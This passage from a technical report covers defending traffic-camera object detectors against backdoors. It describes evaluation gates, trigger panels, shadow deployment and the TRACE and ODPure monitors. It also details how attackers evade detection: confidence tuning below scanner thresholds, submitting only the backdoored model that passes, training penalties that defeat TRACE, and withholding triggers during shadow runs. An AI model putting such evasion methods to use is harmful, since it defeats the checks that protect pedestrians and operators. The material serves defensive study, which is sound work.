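An attacker can also lower the detector's confidence while keeping the attack's success rate high. Cheng and colleagues trained detectors to give triggered objects the wrong class with target confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.51. ODSCAN found patches that worked on every image, with average confidences of 0.73, 0.57 and 0.50. The researchers count this as a success because a clean model's confidence was only 0.002. But ODSCAN's normal threshold is 0.8, so it would have classified all three models as clean. Shen and colleagues report that Django worked at 0.8 and 0.6 but began to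 fail at 0.51.

Better engineering could fix some of these problems, but scanning also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some backdoors are computationally undetectable, meaning no test can find them in a reasonable time. The proofs depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, similar to those that digital signatures rely on.

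One backdoor method adds a signature check to a model. The attacker uses a secret key to make tiny changes to an input that give it a valid signature, which activates the backdoor. A tester who lacks the key and can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find one that makes the altered model's output differ from the original's. In principle, a defender with access to the computation graph might notice the added check.

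The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker trains the model on clean data with the normal procedure but tampers with the random numbers used to set up part of it. Telling the resulting weights apart from those of an untampered model would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. The proof covers certain simple models, such as networks with one hidden layer, and does not extend to modern object detectors. It does rule out a scanner guaranteed to find every backdoor in every type of model with a realistic amount of computing power.

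## Evaluation gates and the backdoored models that pass them

No scanner can rule out a backdoor in a detector on its own, so the release decision usually depends on an evaluation gate, a set of tests with fixed pass marks that the model must meet. Most of these tests measure accuracy on ordinary images. A backdoor is meant to preserve that accuracy, so a gate can work as designed and still approve a backdoored detector.

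### An ordinary release gate

The junction team might hold out 5,000 annotated images from training and set three limits. A new detector must score at least 35 mAP, no class may lose more than five points of average precision, and overall mAP may fall no more than two points below a reference model's. The last limit is called a regression tolerance, and the team needs one because retraining on unpoisoned data also changes the score slightly.

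These figures are assumed, but they resemble limits used elsewhere. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a gate for a small language model that allows accuracy on a fixed set of general tasks to fall by at most two percentage points. The gate also fails any candidate with a missing check, which is a sensible rule for detectors too.

Results from Dunnett and colleagues show how the junction team's gate would treat BadDet+, the attack that penalises a detector during training for recognising triggered objects. These are the disappearance backdoors on COCO:

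| Detector | Clean baseline mAP | Backdoored mAP | Loss | Triggered objects hidden | Two-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 39.2 | 37.99 | 1.21 | 97% | Pass |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 36.07 | 0.93 | 98% | Pass |
| DINO | 50.4 | 44.43 | 5.97 | 98% | Fail |

All three backdoored models clear the 35-point minimum, and two of them stay within the tolerance. The gate rejects the third, DINO, but only because it lost too much accuracy. An engineer would probably blame a poor training run and ask the supplier to retrain the model. All seven attacks on DINO in the COCO tests lowered its accuracy by at least four points, so this detector may be hard to backdoor without such a loss. The researchers report only the mean over all classes, so it is unclear whether the per-class limit would have stopped the other two models.

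A tolerance of half a point would stop all three, but it would also block many legitimate updates. The two-point gate works better on traffic signs, where only one of the four BadDet+ detectors, Faster R-CNN, stays within two points of its baseline, losing between 1.3 and 1.8. FCOS fails by less than a tenth of a point when the trigger has a fixed position, so a slightly looser limit would let it through. An attacker who can only poison the data may also get a model past the gate. Under the older BadDet attack, DINO lost 1.2 points on the same signs. With the trigger present, it gave 94% of the signs the attacker's label and still found the true class of only 6%.

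### Why the baseline has to be honest

The researchers could see these losses only because they had clean models to compare with. A buyer often has a single detector and the supplier's claim about what it should score. A gate that only required a minimum of 40 mAP would approve the backdoored DINO at 44.43 and reject the clean FCOS and Faster R-CNN. If the supplier's model card listed 45 as the normal score for DINO, the backdoored model would appear to have lost about half a point.

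Many teams would use the deployed version as the reference. If that version already contains the backdoor, the new one will match it and pass. Comparing each version only with the last also allows a slow decline. Three updates that each lost 1.99 points would all pass, and together they would lose as much as the backdoored DINO did, although it is unclear whether an attacker could plant a backdoor in stages like this. The gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* limits this decline by testing each candidate on the held-out sets of every earlier release. The junction team could keep one fixed reference model and compare every version with it.

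The best reference is a detector the team trusts, with the same architecture. Dunnett and colleagues made their COCO backdoors by fine-tuning public checkpoints, so a buyer could download the originals and measure the loss directly. The traffic signs had no public weights, so the researchers first had to train their own clean models. A team with its own street images would have to do the same, and would need audited training data.

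The team should run the reference model through the same images and evaluation software as the candidate, because differences in image resizing or confidence cut-offs can change mAP. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to software that writes code, gives this advice about baselines in general. It also recommends writing down the release rule before the first comparison. Otherwise, a team under pressure to ship may see a loss of 2.3 points and then decide that it is acceptable.

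Chance affects the comparison too. To estimate how much, the team can draw 5,000 images at random from its test set, allowing repeats, recalculate the difference between the two models, and repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences gives an approximate range for the true loss. If that range runs from 0.6 to 2.4 points, the test set is too small to show whether the candidate meets a two-point limit.

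### Adding triggers to the test

A stronger gate starts by testing the exact file and software that the camera will run, since conversion can activate a backdoor. *The Frontier Must Grow* requires the serving software to report the candidate's hash and to match the answers from testing on at least 75% of up to eight tasks. The junction team can require much closer agreement on several hundred images. It should also score results by class and by object, because an average over 80 classes can barely change when the model misses nearly every pedestrian.

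The team then adds possible triggers to its test scenes. This trigger panel should cover more than square stickers:

| Panel item | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Squares and chessboards in several colours | Researchers have built many backdoors with such patches |
| Mugs, balls and other everyday objects | They attract little attention and can work from several angles |
| T-shirts, hats and glasses | An attacker can wear them past the camera |
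| Pairs of objects, such as a person with a cup | Some backdoors need both |
| Tints over the whole image | Some triggers have no particular location |
| Objects in the background | A trigger does not have to touch its target |

Reese and colleagues illustrate the last row with a trigger in the middle of a roundabout, where it could pass for public art. Dunnett and colleagues trained separate detectors with green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares, and each design hid at least 93% of traffic signs. The original blue square hid 84% on FCOS and 92% on DINO. An attacker can therefore choose almost any colour, so testing with a panel of blue squares would be an arbitrary guess at the trigger's colour.

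A tester also has to place each item on every class, at several sizes and in several positions. The TrojAI test team often trained its models on images in which the trigger appeared on other classes with the correct label, so the models learned to respond to it only on the intended class. At the junction, a tester who put the right sticker on every van would still miss a backdoor that responds to it only on pedestrians.

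For each object, the team records whether the detector still finds the true class, whether it adds another label, and what happens to the rest of the scene. The team repeats this with a harmless control patch of the same size, position and approximate brightness. The control could be a plain grey square for a chessboard, or another T-shirt for a suspicious T-shirt. Any sticker over a pedestrian's head may hide the pedestrian from the detector, and the control shows how often that happens without a backdoor.

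Suppose the team tests 200 pedestrians both ways. The detector misses 24 with the sticker and 10 with the control, including 7 whom it misses both times. That leaves 17 pedestrians missed only with the sticker and 3 missed only with the control. If the two patches were equally harmful, a split of 17 or more to 3 or fewer in the sticker's direction would occur with probability

(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0013.

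This is strong evidence if the team tested only one sticker, chosen in advance. With a panel of 100 stickers, the chance that at least one looks this bad by luck is about 12%, assuming independent results. The team should retest that sticker on fresh images before raising an alarm.

Running the panel on the clean reference model helps explain a confirmed effect. If the reference model also misses the pedestrians, the sticker probably exploits a natural trojan. That is still a good reason to hold back a detector meant to protect pedestrians, but it isn't evidence of sabotage.

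### How many objects to test

The formula for sampling training images also gives the number of triggered objects to test, if p is now the chance that the trigger works on one object. For a trigger that works 5% of the time, a 95% chance of at least one success on independent objects requires

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4,

or 59 objects.

| How often the trigger works | Objects needed for a 95% chance of one success |
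|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The calculation also works in reverse. If this trigger affects none of 59 objects, the team can say with 95% confidence that it works less than 5% of the time under the conditions tested. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) uses the same formula to limit how often a gate approves flawed models.

A team can easily overestimate how independent its test images are. Fifty-nine consecutive video frames of one pedestrian are closer to one test than to 59, because the clothing, lighting and background hardly change. The team needs images of different people at different times of day.

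A single success is also hard to recognise if the detector misses some objects without the trigger. Suppose it misses 5% of pedestrians with the control patch and 10% with the trigger. A standard comparison of two separate groups, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, needs about 340 pedestrians in each group. Testing the same pedestrians with both patches usually reduces this number. The 59 objects are therefore a minimum, which is enough when the effect almost never occurs without the trigger.

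The larger difficulty is including something close to the real trigger in the panel. If the panel has a 10% chance of containing it, testing 59 objects per item gives about a 9.5% chance of finding the backdoor, and testing a million would not raise that above 10%.

A tester with the correct sticker may still miss the backdoor by putting it in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues trained a standard backdoor with its trigger in the top-left corner, and it worked only about 4% of the time when tested at positions across the whole image. Within an 80-by-80-pixel area in that corner, a 50-pixel trigger worked 51% of the time on average. At a 4% success rate, a tester who chose positions at random would need about 74 images for a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester who knew to use the top-left corner would need 5, and one who always used the opposite corner might never see the effect.

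Computing time rarely limits testing when the team adds triggers digitally. Testing 40 items on five classes at three sizes, with 59 objects per combination, takes 35,400 images, or 70,800 with controls. At the 6.3 milliseconds per image that Zhang and colleagues measured for an unattacked YOLOv5, the detector would process all 70,800 in about seven and a half minutes. Tests with physical objects and a camera take far longer, so the team might reserve them for a few dozen items that an attacker could plausibly carry or wear.

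### Who should hold the tests

The supplier should not run the gate or see its images. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a testing system in which an integration team, separate from the developers, provides the test set and chooses the limits. The system can send each result to an address that the developers cannot access.

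Such secrecy is useful even when everyone is honest, because each pass or fail tells the developers something about the test set. After 32 answers, there are 2³² possible histories, and a developer could have chosen a different next model after each. The test set has to be large enough to remain reliable in all of them. For an accuracy estimate within a chosen margin, with a 99.99% chance of being right, the formulas in the paper give these sizes:

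| Use of the test set | Within 5 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1,843 examples | 46,052 examples |
| 32 models, results kept from developers | 2,536 examples | 63,380 examples |
| 32 models, each result released | 6,279 examples | 156,955 examples |

The figures are for ordinary accuracy. The system did not support more complex scores, and mAP would need its own calculation, but releasing results should increase the required test set size in a similar way. When a test set has reached its limit, Renggli and colleagues replace it and give the old one to the developers for their own use.

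TrojAI shows one way to test software from an outside party. Research teams submitted their scanners in sealed packages, and the US standards agency NIST ran them in virtual machines without network access, on models hidden from the teams. Teams could find ordinary bugs by running their scanners on a small practice set, and NIST limited how often they could submit. The junction team could test a supplier's detector the same way.

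A supplier whose detector fails will want to know why. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends returning the raw evidence so that developers can correct the fault. This suits an in-house team, but an untrusted supplier could use the evidence to learn which stickers are on the panel. The junction team might instead report that pedestrian recall was too low under partial covering and provide a few example images, which it then removes from the test.

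An attacker who knows the gate can train many backdoored detectors and submit only one that passes. Suppose the backdoor costs 2.3 points on average and the loss varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 16% of the detectors would stay within a two-point tolerance. If the attacker trains 20 independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 97%.

These figures are assumed, but it is normal to train models and discard some. For its second object-detection round, the TrojAI test team published 486 models and left out 1,119 that were either not accurate enough or not needed.

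An attacker can estimate clean mAP on similar street scenes, so keeping the test images secret would not prevent this kind of selection. Keeping the trigger panel secret helps more, because an attacker who has seen it can choose a trigger that isn't included or train the detector to ignore every item on the panel. The team can publish the kinds of tests and the accuracy limits but keep the actual stickers, objects and positions private, and it should change some of these private details for each release.

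Someone inside the buyer's organisation could also weaken the gate. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) counts the choice of tests, the thresholds and the rollout policy as parts of the software supply chain. An employee who raises a tolerance from 2 to 20 can let a bad detector pass without changing its weights. The team should sign these settings, as it signs the model, and require a second person to approve any change.

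### Pass marks for scanners

A scanner's published threshold may not suit the junction detector, so the team needs to set its own using clean detectors of the same architecture trained on similar data.

The simplest rule is to flag a new detector if it scores higher than all n clean ones. If the new detector is clean and was trained the same way, it is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The false-alarm rate is then 1/(n + 1), or 5% with 19 clean detectors and 1% with 99. With the 18 clean models that Wang and colleagues had in each setting, it would be 5.3%. Clean detectors from a supplier who trains them differently from the team could cause more false alarms.

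Few teams will train 99 detectors to set one threshold, so some scores will be borderline. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing software agents, proposes three outcomes: deploy, block or manual review. The junction team could pass detectors whose scanner scores fall well within the clean range and have a person review those with the highest scores. When backdoors are rare, most alarms are probably false, so an alarm should delay release until someone investigates, but it should not be enough to reject the detector.

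Adding more checks makes the gate stricter, but it may also reject many good models from honest suppliers. Pollanen studies a mathematical model in which each test wrongly passes 30% of flawed models and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. If a model must pass 20 independent tests, only 36% of good models pass, and almost no flawed ones do. If the tests tend to make mistakes on the same models, with a correlation of 0.3 between their underlying scores, 56% of good models and about one in 1,100 flawed models pass.

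Correlation also increases the number of tests a gate needs. In a pool with 100 flawed models for every good one, Pollanen finds that 8 independent tests are enough for 99% of approved models to be good. The number rises to 74 at a correlation of 0.3 and 5,182 at 0.5, where the gate also rejects more than nine in ten good models. Pollanen calculated these figures rather than measuring real gates.

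The junction team's mAP, per-class precision and recall are likely to be highly correlated for backdoored detectors because all three are computed from the same clean images. Adding a fourth score from those images would mostly reject models without backdoors. A trigger panel or a scanner that uses different evidence should improve detection more. Pollanen considers rules that let a model fail one or two interchangeable tests, but such rules do not apply to mandatory requirements. A wrong hash or malicious loading code should stop a release regardless of the other scores.

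### Testing the gate itself

The team can test its gate by submitting deliberately faulty models. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) reports a test of this kind on language-model software. One faulty version lacked important safety rules, and the other routed support tickets differently. The gate rejected both versions on two datasets, even where the second fault lowered the score for following policy by only 0.02.

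For detectors, a colleague could plant a backdoor with a trigger they choose. The panel's designer must not know the trigger, or the exercise will only confirm that the panel finds triggers it already includes. TrojAI's released detectors would provide further examples, although many of their triggers are polygon patches.

A few dozen backdoored test models can be enough to evaluate a gate. Suppose one in 1,000 submitted detectors is backdoored, the gate passes 90% of clean ones, and the team wants no more than one in 10,000 approved detectors to be backdoored. The gate must then pass no more than about 9% of backdoored detectors. If it blocked all 32 backdoored detectors in a trial, the team could say with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, because 1 − 0.05^(1/32) is about 0.089.

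But this claim requires the 32 backdoors to be a representative sample of those real attackers would use, and nobody has such a sample. Testing 32 versions of BadDet+ with differently coloured squares would show only how well the gate handles BadDet+ with coloured squares.

No known study measures how often real release pipelines stop backdoored detectors, although companies may have run such tests privately. The gates described in these papers are proposals, calculations or systems for other kinds of software. Renggli and colleagues provide limited evidence about practice from users of their testing system. Even experienced engineers at large technology companies could be "clueless" about how to build a reliable enough test set, even though they were only trying to measure accuracy.

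## Shadow deployment and monitoring of live images

An evaluation gate covers only the images and triggers that its designers thought of. In a shadow deployment, the junction team runs the new detector on live images alongside the current one, without acting on the new detector's outputs. This tests the new detector on whatever passes the camera, which may include a trigger that nobody put on the panel.

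### How shadow and canary releases work

During a shadow run, software sends each frame to both detectors. The traffic system receives only the current detector's boxes, and the candidate's boxes go to a log. AWS's *Shadow tests* describes the same arrangement on Amazon's cloud platform, where operators can save or discard the shadow model's responses. The junction team should copy each frame before any resizing or colour conversion, so that the test includes the candidate's own image preparation. If the camera's chip can't run two detectors at once, the team can save the frames and run the candidate on them later, though this won't show whether the candidate is fast enough.

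In a canary release, the candidate's outputs take effect in only a small part of the system. The city might let the new detector control one junction out of fifty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn by trial and error, puts the canary release after offline tests, simulations and a shadow run. It recommends full deployment only once the operator has tested monitoring and rollback. A backdoor is harmless during a shadow run because nothing acts on the candidate's boxes, but at the canary junction a pedestrian the detector misses could be hurt.

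Shadow runs are common in industry. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that over 75% of the company's critical online uses of machine learning included shadow testing in 2025. Uber's automated version mainly checks for prediction drift, a change in the overall pattern of a model's outputs. Models that pass then handle a small share of live traffic, and the platform restores the previous version if error rates, response times or processor load exceed set limits. A detector that missed one pedestrian in a particular T-shirt would change none of those figures. The flooding backdoor in *Detector Collapse* would be easier to notice because it greatly slows the detector.

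Carmakers also use shadow runs to collect training data. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla as the first company to propose selecting data this way on mass-produced cars. According to NVIDIA, a network in Tesla's "shadow mode" makes predictions without controlling the car, and engineers build a training set from its mistakes. One such set had about a million ten-second clips.

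### Matching the boxes of two detectors

To compare the two detectors, the team's software must first work out which boxes refer to the same object. It calculates the IoU of every pair, accepts the pair with the highest value, sets those two boxes aside and repeats until no remaining pair reaches 0.5. This can pair the wrong people in a dense crowd, where an algorithm that maximises the total overlap of all pairs does better.

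The software should ignore class labels at this stage. If it paired only boxes of the same class, a van that the candidate calls a bus would count as a missing van and an extra bus. Here is one hypothetical frame:

| Object | Current detector | Candidate | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left pedestrian | pedestrian 0.91 | pedestrian 0.89 | 0.82 | Agreement |
| Right pedestrian | pedestrian 0.88 | no box | none | Missing box |
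| Van | van 0.86 | bus 0.71 | 0.90 | Different class |
| Litter bin | no box | pedestrian 0.55 | none | Extra box |

Many disagreements between the detectors are trivial. If the operating threshold is 0.5 and the detectors score a distant cyclist at 0.51 and 0.48, only one reports the cyclist, although the scores barely differ. The team can avoid counting such cases by logging boxes down to a confidence of, say, 0.3, and treating an object as missing only if one detector scores it above 0.5 and the other has no logged box for it.

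Comparing two detectors on live images doesn't show which one is right, because nobody has annotated the images. *Step 03*, a tutorial from the software vendor Wallaroo, runs two object detectors in shadow and compares their confidence. Confidence is a poor guide, however, because a backdoored detector can be very confident in its wrong labels, as in BadDet. A person therefore has to look at the frame, preferably without knowing which detector drew which boxes.

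### Faults that a shadow run finds well

A broken conversion usually shows up within minutes. If an engineer has swapped the red and blue channels or supplied the wrong class list, the candidate disagrees with the current detector on a large share of frames. If the two normally disagree on 2% of frames and a fault doubles that rate, then at ten frames a second the team would log about 1,440 disagreements in the first hour instead of the usual 720.

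A general loss of accuracy takes longer to confirm because a better detector also disagrees with its predecessor. The reviewer can label a few hundred disagreements and count how often each detector was right. If the candidate was wrong in 300 of 400 cases, the team should probably not release it.

Data drift, a change in the images themselves, affects both detectors. After the first snowfall, or after someone knocks the camera slightly to one side, the detectors may report a smaller share of pedestrians or disagree more often. A fixed test set collected in summer would not reveal either change.

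Experimental evidence for this benefit comes from a related field. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared isolated tests with shadow runs for software components of robots and similar agents. In each repetition, the shadow runs found on average 17 cases of drifting behaviour and 8 cases of unstable retries that the isolated tests had missed. The retry faults depended on live timing, so they never appeared in isolation. But these were ordinary faults, which appear whenever the conditions are right, whereas an attacker can choose when a trigger appears.

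### When the trigger never appears

If the attacker keeps the trigger away from the camera, the candidate model behaves like an unpoisoned detector throughout the shadow run, however long it lasts. The attacker has good reason to wait, since showing the trigger during a shadow run achieves nothing and leaves a record in the log.

Someone watching a shadow run is in a weaker position than an ordinary black-box tester because they can't choose the inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* showed that even a tester who can submit any input may be unable to find a backdoor. *DeBackdoor* (2025) argues that developers have to look for backdoors before deployment, because if they wait for an attack, it will already have harmed a user.

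### A trigger that appears by chance

Some triggers, such as a T-shirt sold in shops or a common cup, could appear on camera without the attacker's help. The following calculation uses assumed inputs to estimate how likely a shadow run is to reveal such a trigger.

The camera records ten frames a second, which gives 10 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 7 = 6,048,000 frames in a week. If one frame in a million contains the trigger, the week includes about six. The two detectors disagree on 2% of frames, or 120,960, and the six triggered frames are all among them. A reviewer who looks at 1,000 disagreements chosen at random finds at least one triggered frame with probability

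1 − (1 − 1,000/120,960)⁶ ≈ 4.9%.

For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to look at about 47,500 frames. At 3.4 seconds per frame, as in the KITTI study, this would take about 45 hours.

The calculation treats the six triggered frames as separate events, which is optimistic. A person who takes ten seconds to cross the road appears in 100 consecutive frames. If one frame in a million still contains the T-shirt on average, its wearers cross only once in every 100 million frames, or about 0.06 times a week. The chance that the shirt appears at all during the week is then

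1 − e^(−0.0605) ≈ 5.9%.

In the other 94% of weeks, there are no triggered frames to find. If the wearer does cross, the 100 triggered frames are more likely to be sampled, and a random sample of 1,000 disagreements includes at least one of them about 56% of the time. The overall chance of finding the trigger is about 3.3%, even lower than before.

A longer run is more likely to include a trigger of this kind. One camera would need about 50 weeks for a 95% chance of seeing the shirt at least once, while fifty cameras with similar traffic would need one week. A city would therefore learn much more by running the candidate in shadow at every junction than at a single site.

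### Choosing which disagreements to review

The team can save reviewers time by grouping consecutive frames into episodes. If a typical disagreement lasts two seconds, the 120,960 frames form about 6,048 episodes. At ten seconds each, one reviewer could check them all in about 17 hours. Many episodes will be repeats, showing the same reflection in the same shop window.

A ranking reduces the work further:

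| Disagreement | Review |
|---|---|
| Large, clearly visible person or stop sign, above 0.75 in one detector and absent from the other for at least five frames | Every episode |
| Several episodes with the same clothing, sticker or object in view | Every group, side by side |
| Class changes among vehicles | Random sample |
| Small or distant objects | Small random sample |
| Same object and class, slightly different box | Count only |

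The limits in the top row are assumptions, loosely based on the confidence scores in BadDet. If 5% of the episodes fall into that row, the reviewer has about 300 to check, which takes less than an hour. Those episodes would include the T-shirt if its wearer crossed during the run. Checking them raises the chance of finding the T-shirt from 3.3% to at most 5.9%. The chance can't go higher because review cannot find a trigger that never passed the camera.

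Tesla's engineers have used a targeted search of this kind for ordinary errors. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how they noticed flickering bounding boxes around stop signs partly covered by leaves. They trained a model to recognise such signs, sent it to customers' cars and received tens of thousands of similar images. *Failing to Learn* (2017) proposed a more general method, which looks for objects that a detector finds in one image but misses in a very similar one, such as the next frame. Both methods might miss a reliable backdoor, because a shirt that hides its wearer from the detector in every frame causes no flicker.

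A more accurate detector can also serve as the comparison model. In *AdaptAV* (2026), a large cloud model flags mistakes by a smaller model in a vehicle, such as missing a pedestrian crossing the road. This should leave the reviewer with fewer disagreements caused by the comparison model's own errors.

Even then, a reviewer may see a triggered frame without recognising it. If the candidate model missed a pedestrian in a printed shirt, the reviewer will probably record an ordinary error. The shirt becomes suspicious only if the model misses several people wearing it, or if someone tests it deliberately, as with the patches on a trigger panel.

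### When both detectors have the same backdoor

These calculations assume that the current detector detects the pedestrian whom the candidate misses. It may miss the pedestrian too if both versions come from the same poisoned base weights or if the supplier trained both on version 7 of the junction images. When both miss the pedestrian, the log records agreement and no reviewer sees the frame.

*SpecGuard* (2026) examines this problem in language models. It compares a large model with a small "draft" model that proposes words for the large one to accept or reject. If only the large model has the backdoor, the trigger makes the two agree less than usual. The same happens if the draft has a backdoor with a different trigger, because that one stays inactive. But if both have the same trigger and the same malicious response, they agree more than usual. *SpecGuard* therefore raises an alarm for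 deviations in either direction, using the score

s = |α − μ| / σ,

where α is the current rate of agreement, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on clean inputs.

The alarm for unusually high agreement would be much less useful at the junction, because the two detectors already agree on 98% of frames there.

A comparison detector is better if another supplier trained it from different base weights and on different images. Using a different kind of sensor makes it more independent still. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test vehicle that compares the objects found by a camera model with those found by a model using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and makes an emergency stop if the two disagree. A pattern printed on a shirt should have little effect on LiDAR, but the vehicle was tested in only two scenarios, neither involving a backdoor, and the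 LiDAR model could in principle have a backdoor too.

No published study appears to have run a backdoored detector in shadow deployment and counted how often reviewers noticed the backdoor. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) comes closest, but it looks for backdoors by repeating outsourced training runs, not by monitoring live traffic. Uber and AWS present shadow tests as protection against regressions and configuration errors, and neither company claims that the tests find backdoors.

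### How TRACE checks a single image

A monitor that examines each image separately doesn't need a second detector. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, CVPR 2025) presents TRACE, which needs only query access. TRACE changes the image in two ways and checks whether the detector's confidence reacts normally.

For the first change, TRACE blends the image with a series of unrelated backgrounds, such as a fire or an underwater scene. The new image is

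(1 − α)x + αδ,

where x is the original, δ is the background and α is its opacity, for example 0.15. Detectors rely partly on context, so their confidence in an ordinary car or person varies from one background to the next. A patch that creates a ghost pedestrian hardly depends on context. When the researchers blended such a patch with 50 backgrounds, the variance of its confidence was only 0.008.

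Real stop signs are also very stable because they all look alike. TRACE therefore excludes objects that closely resemble a reference photograph of their class, then takes the lowest variance among the remaining objects, B.

This can't reveal a hidden pedestrian, who has no box and therefore no confidence score. To catch this kind of attack, TRACE pastes small pictures of a stop sign at random places in the image and records how confidently the detector finds them. On a clean image, the confidence stays high almost everywhere. It drops sharply near a trigger that hides objects, because the trigger also suppresses detections around it. If the pasted sign covers the trigger, the detector finds the hidden objects again. TRACE measures how much the results vary with the sign's position and calls this variance F.

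The final score is

T = 1/(1 + e^(−F)) − 1/(1 + e^(−B)),

and TRACE flags the image if T exceeds a chosen threshold. With the threshold at zero, the rule simply flags every image for which F is larger than B. Zhang and colleagues report that even this setting, which requires no tuning, had a better average F1 score than the best rival with its ideal thresholds.

### Results against different backdoors

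TRACE's best rival was Detector Cleanse, which Chan and colleagues proposed together with BadDet. It blends pieces of clean objects into each predicted box and checks how uncertain the detector becomes. These are the AUROC scores for YOLOv5 trained on COCO:

| Backdoor | TRACE | Detector Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a ghost object | 0.913 | 0.650 |
| Hides an object | 0.880 | 0.692 |
| Relabels one object | 0.932 | 0.590 |
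| Relabels the whole image | 0.924 | 0.608 |
| Blinds the detector | 0.968 | 0.730 |
| Needs two ordinary objects together | 0.817 | 0.662 |

On the same dataset, TRACE averaged 0.849 for Faster R-CNN and 0.824 for DETR across seven attacks. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Detector Cleanse, because its original code isn't public and the researchers had to rebuild it from its paper.

The weakest result in the table is for triggers made of two ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella. According to the paper's supplementary material, these are harder to detect because the same objects also appear in ordinary scenes. The junction detector could face this kind of trigger, such as the person with a cup in HiddenLayer's demonstration. Zhang and colleagues tested only backdoors that worked more than 90% of the time, so it is unclear how well TRACE would detect a weaker one. Dunnett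 and colleagues did not test BadDet+ against TRACE or any similar monitor.

Older monitors did much worse. STRIP, designed for image classifiers, adds random disturbances to an image and looks for predictions that change abnormally little. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes this as the typical approach for object detectors too. In the TRACE tests, an adapted version of STRIP scored between about 0.47 and 0.73 on the YOLO models trained on COCO, often no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues think such methods fail because they disturb every pixel in the same way, although objects fill only a small part of a typical image.

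### Evading TRACE

An attacker who knows how TRACE works and controls the training can try to make triggered images react normally. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to training whenever TRACE's measurements differed between a clean image and its triggered copy. A larger weight on the penalty makes the backdoor harder to detect but less effective:

| Backdoor | Weight | TRACE's AUROC | Attack success rate |
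|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a ghost object | 0.00001 | 0.942 | 97.5% |
| Creates a ghost object | 0.0005 | 0.620 | 73.3% |
| Hides an object | 0.00001 | 0.851 | 89.3% |
| Hides an object | 0.0001 | 0.576 | 75.2% |
| Relabels one object | 0.00001 | 0.929 | 94.7% |
| Relabels one object | 0.0005 | 0.614 | 68.1% |

The researchers are generous in concluding that TRACE resists such attacks. Evading it significantly lowers the attack's success rate, but in the fourth row the trigger still hides three objects in four, while TRACE does little better than guessing. Many attackers would accept that trade. TRACE provides better evidence against attackers who don't expect it, or who can poison the data but can't add a penalty to the training.

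### False alarms and cost on live video

As with scanners, most of TRACE's alarms would be false because triggered frames are so rare. Suppose it catches 90% of triggered frames and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. On a test set split evenly between triggered and clean frames, these assumed rates would give an F1 of 0.90, close to the 0.88 TRACE averaged for YOLO on COCO. In the week with six triggered frames, it would flag five or six of them and about 604,800 clean frames. To keep false alarms to ten a week, it would have to flag fewer than two clean frames in a million, and the published scores don't show whether any threshold achieves that.

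Each check also takes many runs of the detector. Zhang and colleagues settled on 30 backgrounds and 50 images with pasted signs, so TRACE needs 80 extra runs per image, or 81 with the original. They list the extra time as a limitation but give no figure in seconds. At the 6.3 milliseconds measured for an unattacked YOLOv5 in the Detector Collapse tests, 81 runs one after another would take

81 × 6.3 ms ≈ 0.51 seconds.

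At that speed, a graphics card could check about two frames a second, but the camera produces ten. Processing several copies at once might be faster, and a larger detector would be slower. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres in half a second, so TRACE is too slow to approve every frame before a vehicle brakes.

It is more practical as a check on recorded images. The junction team could run it on one frame from each of the 300 or so high-priority episodes, which would take less than three minutes and produce about 30 false alarms at the assumed rate. The team should also check a random sample of frames on which the detectors agreed, because a backdoor shared by both would appear only in those frames.

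### Removing the trigger from the image

ODPure, developed by Zeng and colleagues, tries to remove a trigger so that the detector can keep working. It makes 45 damaged copies of each image by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and noise, at three strengths each. An image-generating model then repairs each copy, and the detector examines all of them. Real objects tend to survive damage and repair, while a trigger works in only some of the copies. ODPure groups the boxes from all the copies and keeps only the groups with enough support.

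With a chessboard trigger, this removed every ghost object in the tests. Relabelling backdoors still worked 1.5% to 17% of the time, and disappearance backdoors worked 19% to 28% of the time, so some pedestrians would remain hidden. A plain white patch was harder to remove, probably because it has no fine texture to destroy. It still created ghost objects 37% to 57% of the time and relabelled 53% to 73% of objects.

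ODPure takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, 150 times the interval between the junction camera's frames. Zeng and colleagues recommend it for offline safety audits and for checking data, and expect faster image generators to shorten the time. At the current speed, one card would need almost three years to process a week of video, but only about 25 hours to process one frame from each of the 6,048 episodes. If the detector finds a pedestrian only after ODPure has cleaned the image, that frame would be worth inspecting.

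## Confirming an alarm and deciding what to do

Suppose a reviewer finds that the junction detector missed three pedestrians in the same printed shirt, and a scanner also flags the model. Most scanner alarms are false when backdoors are rare, and three misses could be a coincidence. The team needs to know whether the shirt causes the failure before it accuses the supplier or pays for a repair. If the detector already controls traffic, the team should take it out of service before investigating.

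### From an alarm to a repeatable failure

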